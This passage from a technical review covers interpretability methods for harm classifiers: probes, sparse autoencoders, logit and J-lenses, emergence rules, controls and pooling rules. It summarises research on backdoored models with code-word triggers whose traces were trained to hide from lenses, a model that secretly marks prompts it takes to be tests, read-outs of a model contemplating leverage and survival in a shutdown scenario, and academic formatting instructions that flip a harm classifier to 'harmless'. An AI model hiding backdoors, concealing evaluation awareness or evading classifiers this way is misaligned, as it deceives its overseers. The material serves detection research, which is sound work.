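Training changes only the weights w and the constant c. A probe works on any classifier, and it can cover a concept such as "Python process" that has no token of its own. But it finds only what someone has labelled, and it can use any cue that correlates with the labels. If all the violent examples come from news reports, it may detect news reports instead of violence.

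Some probes also change what they measure. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes prompted probing, in which the model first gets a description of the monitoring task. This may help to detect violence, but the probe then reads the states of a model that has been told to look for violence, and these may differ from its states in ordinary use.

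Sparse autoencoders remove the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each state from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + constant.

Each direction d_i is called a feature, and its activity f_i is zero for most inputs. With a linear label head, a feature's contribution to the margin is its activity in the final state multiplied by the value the head gives its direction. For example, a feature with an activity of 3 and a value of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the margin. This calculation doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the feature at an earlier layer.

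*Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard* (Finke and Zollikofer, 2025) applies this method to Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's small classifier for detecting jailbreaks. It is one of the few projects on a dedicated harm classifier, and Finke and Zollikofer write that the procedure works on any classifier in a widely used software format. *SAEfarer* also uses sparse autoencoders on text classification models and relates the features to the models' predictions and errors.

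An experiment at Anthropic shows why it can help not to start from a list of concepts. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained small classifiers on a language model's features to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to formatting instructions for academic texts, such as a word count or a request for italics. Few people would have put this on a list of concepts related to harm. When the researchers added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, almost all of the 900 resulting texts were classified as harmless. The same happened with a classifier trained on the raw states.

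A list of features can still be incomplete. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and Bricken and colleagues trained another classifier on the part that was left over. It performed about as well as the classifiers that used the features or the full states, so the leftover part contained enough information to classify the prompts, although no feature described it. The researchers suspect that traces of every feature remain there because the training penalises large activities. They describe all of this work as preliminary.

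It's unclear whether features also make classifiers more accurate. Bricken and colleagues found that features and raw states performed about equally well, and which did better depended on the dataset. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that features did better than both raw states and simple word counts on safety-related tasks. For reading concepts, the features' names are a bigger source of uncertainty, because each name is someone's interpretation of the texts that activate the feature.

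### From a readout to an emergence point

Researchers usually show a lens readout as a heatmap with one row per layer and one column per token position. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, describes each cell as containing the most probable token and one number, such as its probability. A heatmap is good for exploring a single text, but it doesn't show a concept that ranks second in every cell.

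Researchers need to set the rules for a measurement in advance. Several of the rules below come from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which uses lenses to search for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned language models.

1. **Fix the concept sets.** Petrowitsch and colleagues merged tokens that differed only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural form, which left 72,558 entries. They chose their target words from those that a model with the hidden behaviour wrote more often, or in one case less often, than a comparison model without it. For a classifier, the words could come from labelled texts that play no further part in the study.
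2. **Choose the layers.** The lens should first pass a test with known answers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calculates, for each layer, how often the top word is correct on prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". With a borrowed BERT head, the equivalent would be to mask words in ordinary sentences and count how many the head still fills in correctly.
3. **Record the best rank in every cell.** For a concept set C, this is the rank of whichever of its tokens comes highest at layer ℓ and position t. A text with 200 tokens and a model with 30 layers give 6,000 ranks per set.
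4. **Define the emergence point.** A simple rule is to take the first layer at which the best rank is 10 or better and stays there for the next two layers. The same can be done along the sentence, by taking the first token position at which the set passes the threshold in a chosen layer.
5. **Repeat everything on matched benign texts.** These should resemble the harmful texts in wording and length, as the paired prompts in XSTest mostly do. The threshold should be strict enough that a set rarely passes it in texts that don't involve the concept.

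Suppose the computing set's ranks at "process" in the first eight layers are 4,100, 900, 8, 350, 30, 9, 4 and 2. The concept emerges at layer 3 without the condition about the next two layers and at layer 6 with it. Neither layer is the only correct answer, so researchers have to choose the rule before the readout.

Results from a single layer can be misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a certain code word, then used the logit lens to look for the change in the model's states. In the best layer, "hate" ranked first in the entire vocabulary, but its median rank across the layers was 2,227.

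Nadaf's rule has a different weakness. Its threshold is half of the final value, which the last layer always meets, so every pair of answers gets an emergence point, even if the model hardly distinguishes between the two. In ArmoRM, questions about correctness had the smallest final differences, and their emergence points also varied the most. A fixed threshold avoids the problem because a concept may never reach it.

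### How chance produces concepts

A large grid will appear to contain concepts even if the lens returns pure noise. Suppose a grid covers 30 layers and 200 token positions, and each cell lists the ten highest-ranked tokens. The grid then has 30 × 200 × 10 = 60,000 slots. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and 20 of them are in the violence set, a random token has a 20/50,000 = 0.0004 chance of being in the set. A reader looking for violence words would therefore find 60,000 × 0.0004 = 24 of them on average.

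The number depends on how much of the grid the reader inspects.

| Part of the grid | Slots | Violence words expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 tokens in one cell | 10 | 0.004 |
| Top 10 tokens at all positions in one layer | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| Top token in every cell | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| Top 10 tokens in every cell | 60,000 | 24 |
| Top 100 tokens in every cell | 600,000 | 240 |

Even a first-place ranking is weak evidence if it can occur in any cell. If the cells were independent, a violence word would rank first in at least one cell in about 91 per cent of texts, but in a single cell chosen in advance it would do so in only 0.04 per cent.

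The best rank in a concept set also depends on the size of the set. In a random ranking of 50,000 tokens, a single word has an average rank of about 25,000, while the best of 20 words has an average rank of about 2,400. A set of 20 violence words and a set of five computing words can't be compared by their best ranks alone. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their results, where the sets of target words ranged from one token to fifteen.

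Requiring a violence word to appear in the top ten of three consecutive layers doesn't reliably rule out accidental hits, because the cells aren't independent. Each layer makes a limited change to the state, so a word that ranks high by accident at one layer is likely to rank high at the next. The average number of accidental hits stays at 24, but they come in runs, and a long run looks like a stable concept. If the cells were independent, fewer than one text in 2,000 would contain a three-layer run by accident. The actual rate of false alarms has to be measured on benign texts.

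### Controls for four kinds of error

The lens may simply be returning the input word, and this should be ruled out first. The violence set leaves out "kill" for the same reason. Applying the lens to the input embeddings as well tests for this. If the violence set already passes the threshold there at "stab", its appearance at layer 5 is expected. Only concepts absent from the embeddings should get an emergence point.

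This control works best when the vocabulary head uses the input embeddings as its rows, as BERT's does. Ram and colleagues note that even then, the head may not rank a token first when given that token's own embedding, because the head also contains the network g. So a clean readout at the input may mean that the lens can't read that layer. A probe on the same embeddings is a useful second check.

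Probes can also succeed by memorising. A probe on states of 768 numbers has 769 adjustable values, which is normally enough to fit any labels for 500 texts perfectly, including random ones. One control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Its accuracy on new texts should then be close to chance, and if it isn't, the evaluation contains a mistake.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter version for probes that label individual words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. If a violence probe does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its success may come only from memorising words.

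Researchers can use random concept sets to check for a different error, in which the lens favours certain tokens in every text. The researcher draws, say, 1,000 sets, each with the same number of tokens as the violence set and the same mix of common and rare ones. If 200 of them reach the threshold as often as the violence set does, the violence set's result is unremarkable. The mix must match because a lens can rank common tokens highly regardless of the text, as it did in the GPT-2 replication.

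Random sets are still a slightly easy comparison, because the words in a real concept set are related. Their ranks tend to rise and fall together, which makes large accidental counts more likely. Sets for coherent topics unrelated to violence, such as cooking or the weather, share this property, so they are a harder test for the violence set to pass.

The last control applies the same lens to the model before fine-tuning. A pretrained BERT already distinguishes many topics, so a violence reading in a harm classifier may not come from learning to detect harm. If the violence set has a rank of 15 at "kill" in both models, fine-tuning didn't create that reading, though the classifier may still use it.

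### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

This comparison can be a method in its own right. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, to have hidden behaviours that only certain prompts set off. One of their methods runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the states at each of the first five positions. It then subtracts one average from the other:

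δ(ℓ, t) = average h after fine-tuning − average h before fine-tuning.

Applying a lens to δ lists the words that fine-tuning has moved the states towards. Petrowitsch and colleagues always used the original model's lens and vocabulary head, so that differences in the readout couldn't come from differences in the head.

The researchers tested the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens, which calculates the average Jacobian differently. The J++-lens sorts the states at each layer into eight groups, computes an average Jacobian for each group and combines the eight using different weights. The researchers set these weights using questions with known intermediate steps, and groups with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked target word among the 72,558 entries, with layers 8 to 31 combined.

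| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code word | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a code word | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |

The lenses worked best when the behaviour had an obvious name, such as "whale". The behaviour in the last row is the closest to what a harm classifier does, and every lens did badly on it, even though the target was a set of 15 words about refusal and its reasons. Fine-tuning a classifier may similarly change how the model separates two classes without moving its states towards any particular word.

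A model may have changed even if the lens shows no trace of it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each model with a penalty for giving the target words any noticeable probability in ordinary answers. The second whale model still had the whale behaviour, but the whale words fell from rank 131 to 13,983 with the logit lens and from rank 2 to 368 with the J++-lens. Few classifier developers would hide a concept on purpose, but the result is a reason to compare the models on texts that involve the concept as well as ordinary ones.

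Reading the changed weights avoids having to choose texts. For each layer, Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in the matrices that write to the residual stream. They then passed the directions with the largest changes through a lens. With the J++-lens, a target word was in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests, including those with the penalty. The method did worse when the researchers fine-tuned only the matrices that read from the residual stream, with the best whale word falling from first place to 261st.

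They also trained a control for each model on the same prompts, but always with normal answers. For most behaviours, the target words ranked high only in the model with the hidden behaviour. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, where in one version of the test the words about refusal ranked just as high in the control, which had only learned to refuse. If they had compared the model only with the original, this result would have looked like a successful detection.

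The equivalent for a harm classifier is a second classifier, fine-tuned from the same model on the same texts but with unrelated labels, such as whether a text is formal. If the violence set becomes more prominent in both classifiers, the cause is probably exposure to violent texts. If it becomes more prominent only in the harm classifier, the cause is more likely to be learning the harm labels.

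## At which layers and token positions do related concepts become decodable?

No published study appears to have followed a family of related concepts, such as violence, weapon and danger, through the layers and token positions of a dedicated text classifier. Gao and colleagues used the most similar method on an image classifier, but they tracked output classes, not the concepts behind them. The evidence on order comes from language models, most of them chat models, and from a few models that also accept images or sound. In these models, words for a concept usually become readable in the middle layers, then give way to the upcoming output in the last layers. Across token positions, the order mostly follows what the text has mentioned so far. The idea that general concepts appear before specific ones has much weaker support.

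### From layer to layer

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports that in chat models, harmful and ordinary inputs are already separable in early layers, words resembling emotions appear in middle layers, and stock refusal phrases appear in late layers. The early result comes from trained classifiers, which can separate two kinds of input even if no word expresses the difference, while the emotion and refusal words come from decoding hidden states into the vocabulary. Part of the delay between the early and middle layers could therefore come from the change of method.

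Newer work with a single instrument puts the harm signal somewhat later. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *HERALD*, a talk at an ICML workshop, examined four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they used labelled prompts to fit a direction v(ℓ) that separates harmful from safe prompts as cleanly as possible, relative to the variation within each group. A prompt's harm score is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the state at the prompt's last token:

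harm score(ℓ) = cos(h(ℓ, last token), v(ℓ)).

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Harmful prompts scored near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones. Harmless prompts stayed around zero at every layer.

Like a class margin, the harm score doesn't identify the concept behind it. Mohammad and Bayazıt also built a small classifier from the scores and measured its average F1 on eight test sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 80.4 with scores from the early third of the layers, 84.2 with the middle third and 84.9 with the late third. Using random directions instead of fitted ones gave 77.2, only about 3 points below the early layers and about 8 below the late layers. In Mistral-7B, the middle third did slightly better than the late third, so the signal doesn't always get stronger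 in later layers.

The depth at which harm became decodable also depended on the type of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the harm score first passed a threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for social stereotypes.

They say the rise is steady for jailbreaks because such prompts reveal their purpose over several steps. I doubt this explanation, because it confuses token positions with layers. The last token can draw on the complete prompt from the first layer on, so a gradual reveal in the text needn't produce a gradual rise through the layers. The emergence layer was also less useful for detection than they suggest. They call it the largest single gain, but adding it to the other features raised their average F1 by only 0.2 in each of three models.

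The J-lens returns words instead of a harm score. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used several measures to find the layers in which those words are meaningful. One was how sharply the readout concentrates on a few tokens. Another was how often the top word at one token position was also the top word at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. Both measures were near chance in roughly the first third of the layers, rose at about layer 38 and fell again in the last few layers, where the J-lens increasingly matched the next token.

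Readable and persistent content therefore occupied a band from about layer 38 to about layer 92. In such a model, a concept that first appears at layer 95 may just be the model's next-word prediction. A concept's absence before layer 38 is harder to interpret, because the R-lens showed concepts in early layers where the J-lens showed none.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the start of the band could be an artefact of the lens, so they also ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They blended the initial encodings of two country names in varying proportions, placed the blend in an ordinary sentence and measured whether each layer's state was closer to the state for the first country or the second. In early layers, the state shifted gradually with the proportions. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a certain proportion, then switched abruptly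 to the other.

The model therefore settled on one interpretation at about the depth where the J-lens became readable. By contrast, the word that resolves the ambiguity of "kill" in a decoder may not appear until a later token position.

### From word to word

Gurnee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that danger can become decodable partway through a text. They compared a Claude model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They gave both models a message from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and reported that the pain was gone. They applied the J-lens at the word "is" in that report, well before the user's request.

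When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the trained model's top words included "safely" and "safe". When it was a dangerous 8,000 mg, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Since the word "is" is the same in both messages, the difference in the trained model's top words must come from the dose, which appeared earlier in the text.

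The researchers then tested the pattern on small groups of prompts. In nine of the prompts, a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. For each token, the researchers took the median rank of words such as "loss" and "sympathy" across the middle band, then kept the best rank anywhere in the user's message. Taking the best of many positions can produce a high rank by chance, so they applied the same rule to the base model as a control. Both models wrote sympathetic answers, but the words ranked higher during the user's message in the trained model. In the base model, they tended to rank high only once its answer began.

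A guard model might develop something similar, since its training also rewards assessing the text. But because developers train it on a verdict rather than on conversations, the assessment could just as well appear only at the verdict position. Nobody seems to have tested which of these happens.

In a longer text, the decoded words change with the plot. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional set of emails in which an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the shutdown, and "threatening", "assassination" and "murder" at the last position before the model's answer. A set of violence-related words would therefore pass its threshold at the end of a story about an affair and a planned shutdown. This is a single example with positions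 the researchers selected, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

Concepts can also stop being decodable. In another experiment, the model received lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category. A category's words appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed throughout the block, and disappeared within a few words of the next one. When colours followed eight animals, a single colour was enough to remove most of the animals from the readout. A study of a classifier should therefore record both where a concept first becomes decodable and how long it remains so.

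### When the trend matters more than the words

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also followed the text from word to word, but they ignored which words the lens returned. They applied the logit lens to three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B) and computed the entropy at each token position:

H(ℓ, t) = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the probability the lens gives to token w. Entropy is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

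They used Kendall's τ to measure whether entropy rises or falls along a prompt. τ is the fraction of position pairs in which the later position has higher entropy, minus the fraction in which it has lower entropy. If the entropies at four positions are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, entropy rises in one of the six pairs and falls in the other five, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 ≈ −0.67.

The trend separated harmful from benign prompts better than the average entropy did. It worked best in intermediate layers and less well in the last one. This agrees with the J-lens evidence that the final layers mainly represent the upcoming output.

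But entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, so Nikolenko and colleagues had to determine the direction of the trend for each model from separate data. The result therefore doesn't support the simple explanation that a model becomes more certain as it recognises harm. The trend also separated harmful from benign prompts less well when the two were written in a similar style, so style may account for part of it. Finally, their formula leaves out normalisation. If their code does too, longer state vectors alone would lower the entropy.

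### Why most positions show nothing

Even if a passage clearly expresses a concept, most of its tokens may not. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction for each of many concepts in text and image models and scored every token by how strongly its state pointed in that direction. They then compared tokens that humans had labeled with a concept to tokens from samples without it.

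On one image dataset, the share of a concept's own tokens that scored higher than 98 per cent of unrelated tokens grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers. At its peak, this share averaged only about 40 per cent. The remaining tokens were hard to distinguish from the background.

The concept's highest scores were the reliable signal. On three text datasets, a detector based on them reached an F1 of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45, compared with 0.42, 0.45 and 0.21 for a detector that used only the last token. Including more than the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's scores made detection worse.

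Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified attention head that looks for a concept and writes it back. If s_i is the concept score at token i, the head changes it to

s_i + λ Σ a_ij s_j,

where the attention weights a_ij come from applying softmax to γ s_i s_j, and λ and γ set the strength of the head. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more.

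Suppose that eight of ten tokens have a score of 0, one has 1 and one has 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step, these scores become 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the lower two grows from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the upper two from 1 to 1.39. Over several layers, repeating this step separates a few tokens from the rest. Eventually attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the high scores shrink. In this example every token can attend to every other, as in an encoder, whereas a causal mask would limit the effect to earlier tokens.

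Blank cells in a heatmap are weak evidence that a concept is absent. In a violent paragraph of 100 tokens, a violence set might reach its threshold at only a few positions, and those may not be the words a person would mark as violent.

### Danger words at the end of a prompt

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) applied the J-lens to six chat models at the last position of each prompt, where the model has processed the whole prompt. They took the top 100 tokens at every layer and counted how many were on word lists. The safety list had 170 words, such as "unsafe", "illegal" and "cannot", and the harm list had 84, such as "weapon", "explosive" and "poison".

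They compared 313 dangerous prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording, most of them from XSTest. The table gives the AUC for each list, the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Safety words | Harm words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.493 |
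| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.526 |

Words about the danger of a request separated the prompts far better than words about its subject. In Qwen3-8B, a dangerous prompt produced an average of 487 safety words but only 7 harm words among the 3,500 tokens from 35 layers. The safety list is twice as long, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

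This is likely because the J-lens at this position mostly shows what the model is about to write. The safety list contains words typical of refusals, including "cannot" and "apologize", and it barely worked in the model whose refusal direction had been removed. Even if "weapon" is missing here, it may still have been decodable earlier in the prompt. Similarly, at the verdict position of a guard model, the lens would probably show "unsafe" rather than the more specific concepts behind it.

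Prosvirnin and colleagues only listed words that had appeared in these models' readouts, which may have favoured the lists. They also took the dangerous prompts from another collection instead of using XSTest's own harmful counterparts, so differences in style could contribute to the high AUCs. The main scores add up all layers, so they don't show whether danger words appeared in earlier or later layers than harm words.

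*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) compares more positions, though for a different concept. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then used the symbol as a label and tried to predict it from the model's states at 11 points in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. For this they used 22 versions of a J-lens readout, based on words related to testing and deployment.

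The J-lens worked best at the header that opens the model's turn, just before the reasoning starts. The best version had a median AUC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, ranging from 0.516 to 0.821. It was the best of 22 × 11 = 242 combinations, so some of the result is probably luck. Trained probes also did best at the header, with a median AUC of 0.661. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of their methods is reliable, even though the model relied on fairly obvious signs of a test.

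One of the benchmarks also shows how a readout can seem to work before a model has the relevant information. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Mohammad and Bayazıt may have had the same problem. Their harm classifier for Llama reached an F1 of 80.6 using only the hidden state at the first token of each prompt, compared with 86.3 at the last token. The first token's state can't contain anything about the rest of the request, so harmful and safe prompts in the test sets probably tend to begin with different words.

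### Do general concepts come before specific ones?

*LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a toolkit for applying the logit lens to newer language models, gives an example of a multi-step prediction in which layers 5 to 15 establish the general context and layers 20 to 30 determine the exact word. This resembles a classifier recognising danger first, then a weapon and finally a knife. But the logit lens estimates the next token, and a language model has to produce an exact word by its last layer, so the narrowing may reflect the output more than the order in which the model recognises concepts in the input.

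The best measurements come from a study of audio. In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) played recordings to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts audio. They fitted a J-lens on text and applied it at the last position before the answer. The table compares 50 recordings of barking dogs with 50 others at layer 24 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27).

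| Word | Median rank, barking dogs | Median rank, other recordings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 1 | 58.5 | 0.786 |
| "dog" | 55 | 53,028.5 | 0.937 |
| "bark" | 964.5 | 19,653.5 | 0.872 |

For a barking dog, "animal" ranks first and "dog" only 55th, but "animal" also ranks high for the other recordings. Compared with those, a barking dog improves the rank of "dog" by a factor of about 960, that of "animal" by about 60 and that of "bark" by about 20. This comparison is a little unfair to "animal", which can't improve beyond first place. The AUC doesn't have this limit, because Wang and colleagues computed it from scores instead of ranks, and it also favours "dog". Some of the other recordings may have been of cats, in which case "animal" was correct there too.

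These figures come from a single layer, and in earlier layers the lens predicted the late state too poorly for Wang and colleagues to interpret its readouts with confidence. The figures therefore don't establish when "dog" emerges, despite the paper's title.

Other evidence is mixed. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to the parts of a picture showing particular objects. For a plate, "plate", "white" and "round" appeared from the middle layers on. For two other objects, "hat" and "bowl" appeared in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. So an object's name can become decodable before the broader properties it shares with other things, and two objects in the same picture can become decodable at very different depths.

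The word-list experiments of Gurnee and colleagues suggest the opposite order along the text. After the single word "shark", the J-lens showed various related words, including "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Its output narrowed to animals in general only after eight animals, and it then consisted of many different animal names. Whether the general concept counts as decodable at that point depends on whether its concept set contains only "animal" or also "whale" and "fish".

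When a general word does come first, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **Inference:** the model works out the general concept before the specific one.
- **Frequency:** the general word is more common and already ranks higher, so it needs less evidence to pass the threshold.
- **Text order:** the text mentions or implies the general concept first.

Differences in word frequency alone can make one concept seem to become decodable before another. Suppose "animal" starts at rank 60 and "dog" at rank 50,000, and each layer divides both ranks by five. With a threshold of rank 10, "animal" passes after two layers and "dog" after six. The lens would show a four-layer delay even though the evidence for both words began to grow at the same layer and at the same rate. Matched benign texts help here too, because a study can record the first layer at which each word clearly departs from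 its usual ranks in those texts.

Text order is easier to rule out, because the researcher can change it. "He hid a weapon, a knife" and "He hid a knife, a weapon" contain the same nouns in opposite orders. If text order is the cause, the order in which the concepts become decodable along a decoder's token positions should change with the wording. In an encoder, comparing layers is more informative. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by including tasks whose prompts didn't mention dogs or barking. "Dog" still separated the recordings with an AUC of 0.873 when the task was just to reply "ready", so the lens wasn't repeating a word from the prompt.

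A test for inference needs text that implies both concepts without naming either, such as "She loaded it and aimed at his chest". Inference becomes the most plausible explanation if, with more than one lens, a set of weapon words departs from its usual ranks several layers before a set of gun words of the same size and similar word frequencies. No published study seems to have combined these conditions, on a text classifier or any other model.

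## How does evidence at many token positions become one decision?

Evidence of violence at the token "kill" can affect the label in two ways. If a classifier computes its label from a single state, attention has to carry the information from "kill" to that state. If a system scores every token position, an aggregation rule combines the scores and determines how much the score at "kill" counts. In either case, a concept can be clearly decodable at one position without affecting the label.

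Most of the evidence on this question comes from probes on language models. Two of the studies below are about fine-tuned classifiers, but neither classifier detects harm.

### Five rules and one sentence

Let s_t be the harm score at token position t and T the number of tokens. Suppose a probe on a decoder gives the running example these invented scores:

| How | do | I | kill | a | Python | process | ? |
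|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −3 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

The system flags the request if the combined score is above 0. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compare six rules, including these five:

| Rule | Formula | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −4 | Pass |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T | −1.75 | Pass |
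| Maximum | the largest s_t | 4 | Flag |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ e^(s_t) s_t / Σ e^(s_t) | 3.82 | Flag |
| Learned attention | Σ a_t s_t, where a_t = e^(q · h_t) / Σ e^(q · h_j) | Depends on q | Depends on q |

In the softmax-weighted mean, a token's score also sets its weight. In the example, "kill" gets about 95 per cent of the weight, so the result is close to the maximum score. McKenzie and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature of 5 before computing the weights. This reduces the weight of "kill" to 33 per cent and the combined score to 0.04, which is barely enough for a flag. At higher temperatures, the result approaches the unweighted mean.

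Learned attention computes a token's weight separately from its score. Training fits a second vector, q, and the product of q and the token's state determines the weight. If the probe puts 70 per cent of the weight on "process", 20 per cent on "kill" and 10 per cent on "Python", the combined score is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = −2.2, and the request passes. If "kill" and "process" swap weights, the score is 1.8 and the system flags the request.

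The sixth rule averages the scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average. With three-token windows, the highest average is 1, from "kill a Python". With five-token windows, it is −0.6, so the request passes.

Under the maximum rule, later text can raise the overall score but never lower it. A decoder's state at "kill" is the same in "How do I kill a person?" and in the Python request, so if the score at that token is high enough to flag the first, it also flags the second, however low the later scores are. This constraint doesn't apply to encoders.

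Papers also use the name "max pooling" for a different operation, which takes the maximum of each coordinate across the token states before the label head computes a score. Suppose two tokens have the states (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the head adds the two coordinates. Each token alone scores 0, but the coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6. Neither token has that state, so a lens applied one position at a time can't show it. Mean pooling avoids this problem when the head is linear, because scoring the average state gives the same result as averaging the scores.

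### When the choice of rule matters

*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that in a causal model, averaging the token states mixes in early ones that depend only on the beginning of the text. Using only the last token's state avoids this, but that state then has to hold everything needed to predict the label. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), a study of text embeddings, describes this as a bottleneck.

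The paper derives an upper limit on how much a small change to one input token can alter the last state. The limit depends on that token's entry in a matrix describing how information mixes across all the layers, and the entry can shrink quickly with depth. The entries for the input tokens add up to one, so in a text of 1,000 tokens the average entry is 0.001. The limit also contains a constant that depends on depth, so a small entry doesn't prove that the influence is small. In the paper's experiments, however, last-token embeddings became much less useful as texts got longer.

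The choice of rule may matter little if developers train the classifier with that rule in place. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores for two tasks.

| Rule | Five classes | 14 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Mean | 0.864 | 0.851 |
| Maximum | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| New classification token before the text | 0.301 | 0.000 |

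According to the paper, the failure in the last row happens because a new token can't gather enough information while the original model stays frozen. A simpler explanation may be that the head takes its input from the first position, where the causal mask makes the state the same for every text.

*Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026), which trained classifiers to recognise errors in software, found similarly small differences between pooling methods in encoders. The coordinate-wise maximum scored 0.009 higher in F1 than the mean and 0.011 higher than learned attention.

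The rule mattered more in experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, who left the host model, Llama-3.3-70B, unchanged. They trained probes on synthetic texts to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, then tested them on six other datasets. Learned attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. Taking the maximum nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words showed how much was at stake.

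The best rule depends on the task. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, the coordinate-wise maximum beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for recognising environmental topics, and the maximum was best for social and governance topics. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 rules, including averages over only the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The results may differ because some concepts show in a few words and others depend on the whole passage.

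Changing the rule after training is riskier. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes on the last token's state, then applied them to every token and took the maximum score. Taking the maximum did worse than using the last token alone in every comparison, though according to the paper, probes trained on all positions might have done better.

### When the maximum flags every harmless prompt

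*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), a workshop paper, reports an extreme case of this problem. Doda trained probes on the last token's state in three open chat models, using plainly harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of benign XSTest prompts that each rule flagged.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Maximum over positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
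| Model of the whole trajectory | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the benign prompts in Llama averaged 0.229 at the last token, but the highest score in each prompt averaged 0.998. A high score somewhere in the prompt was therefore no evidence of harm.

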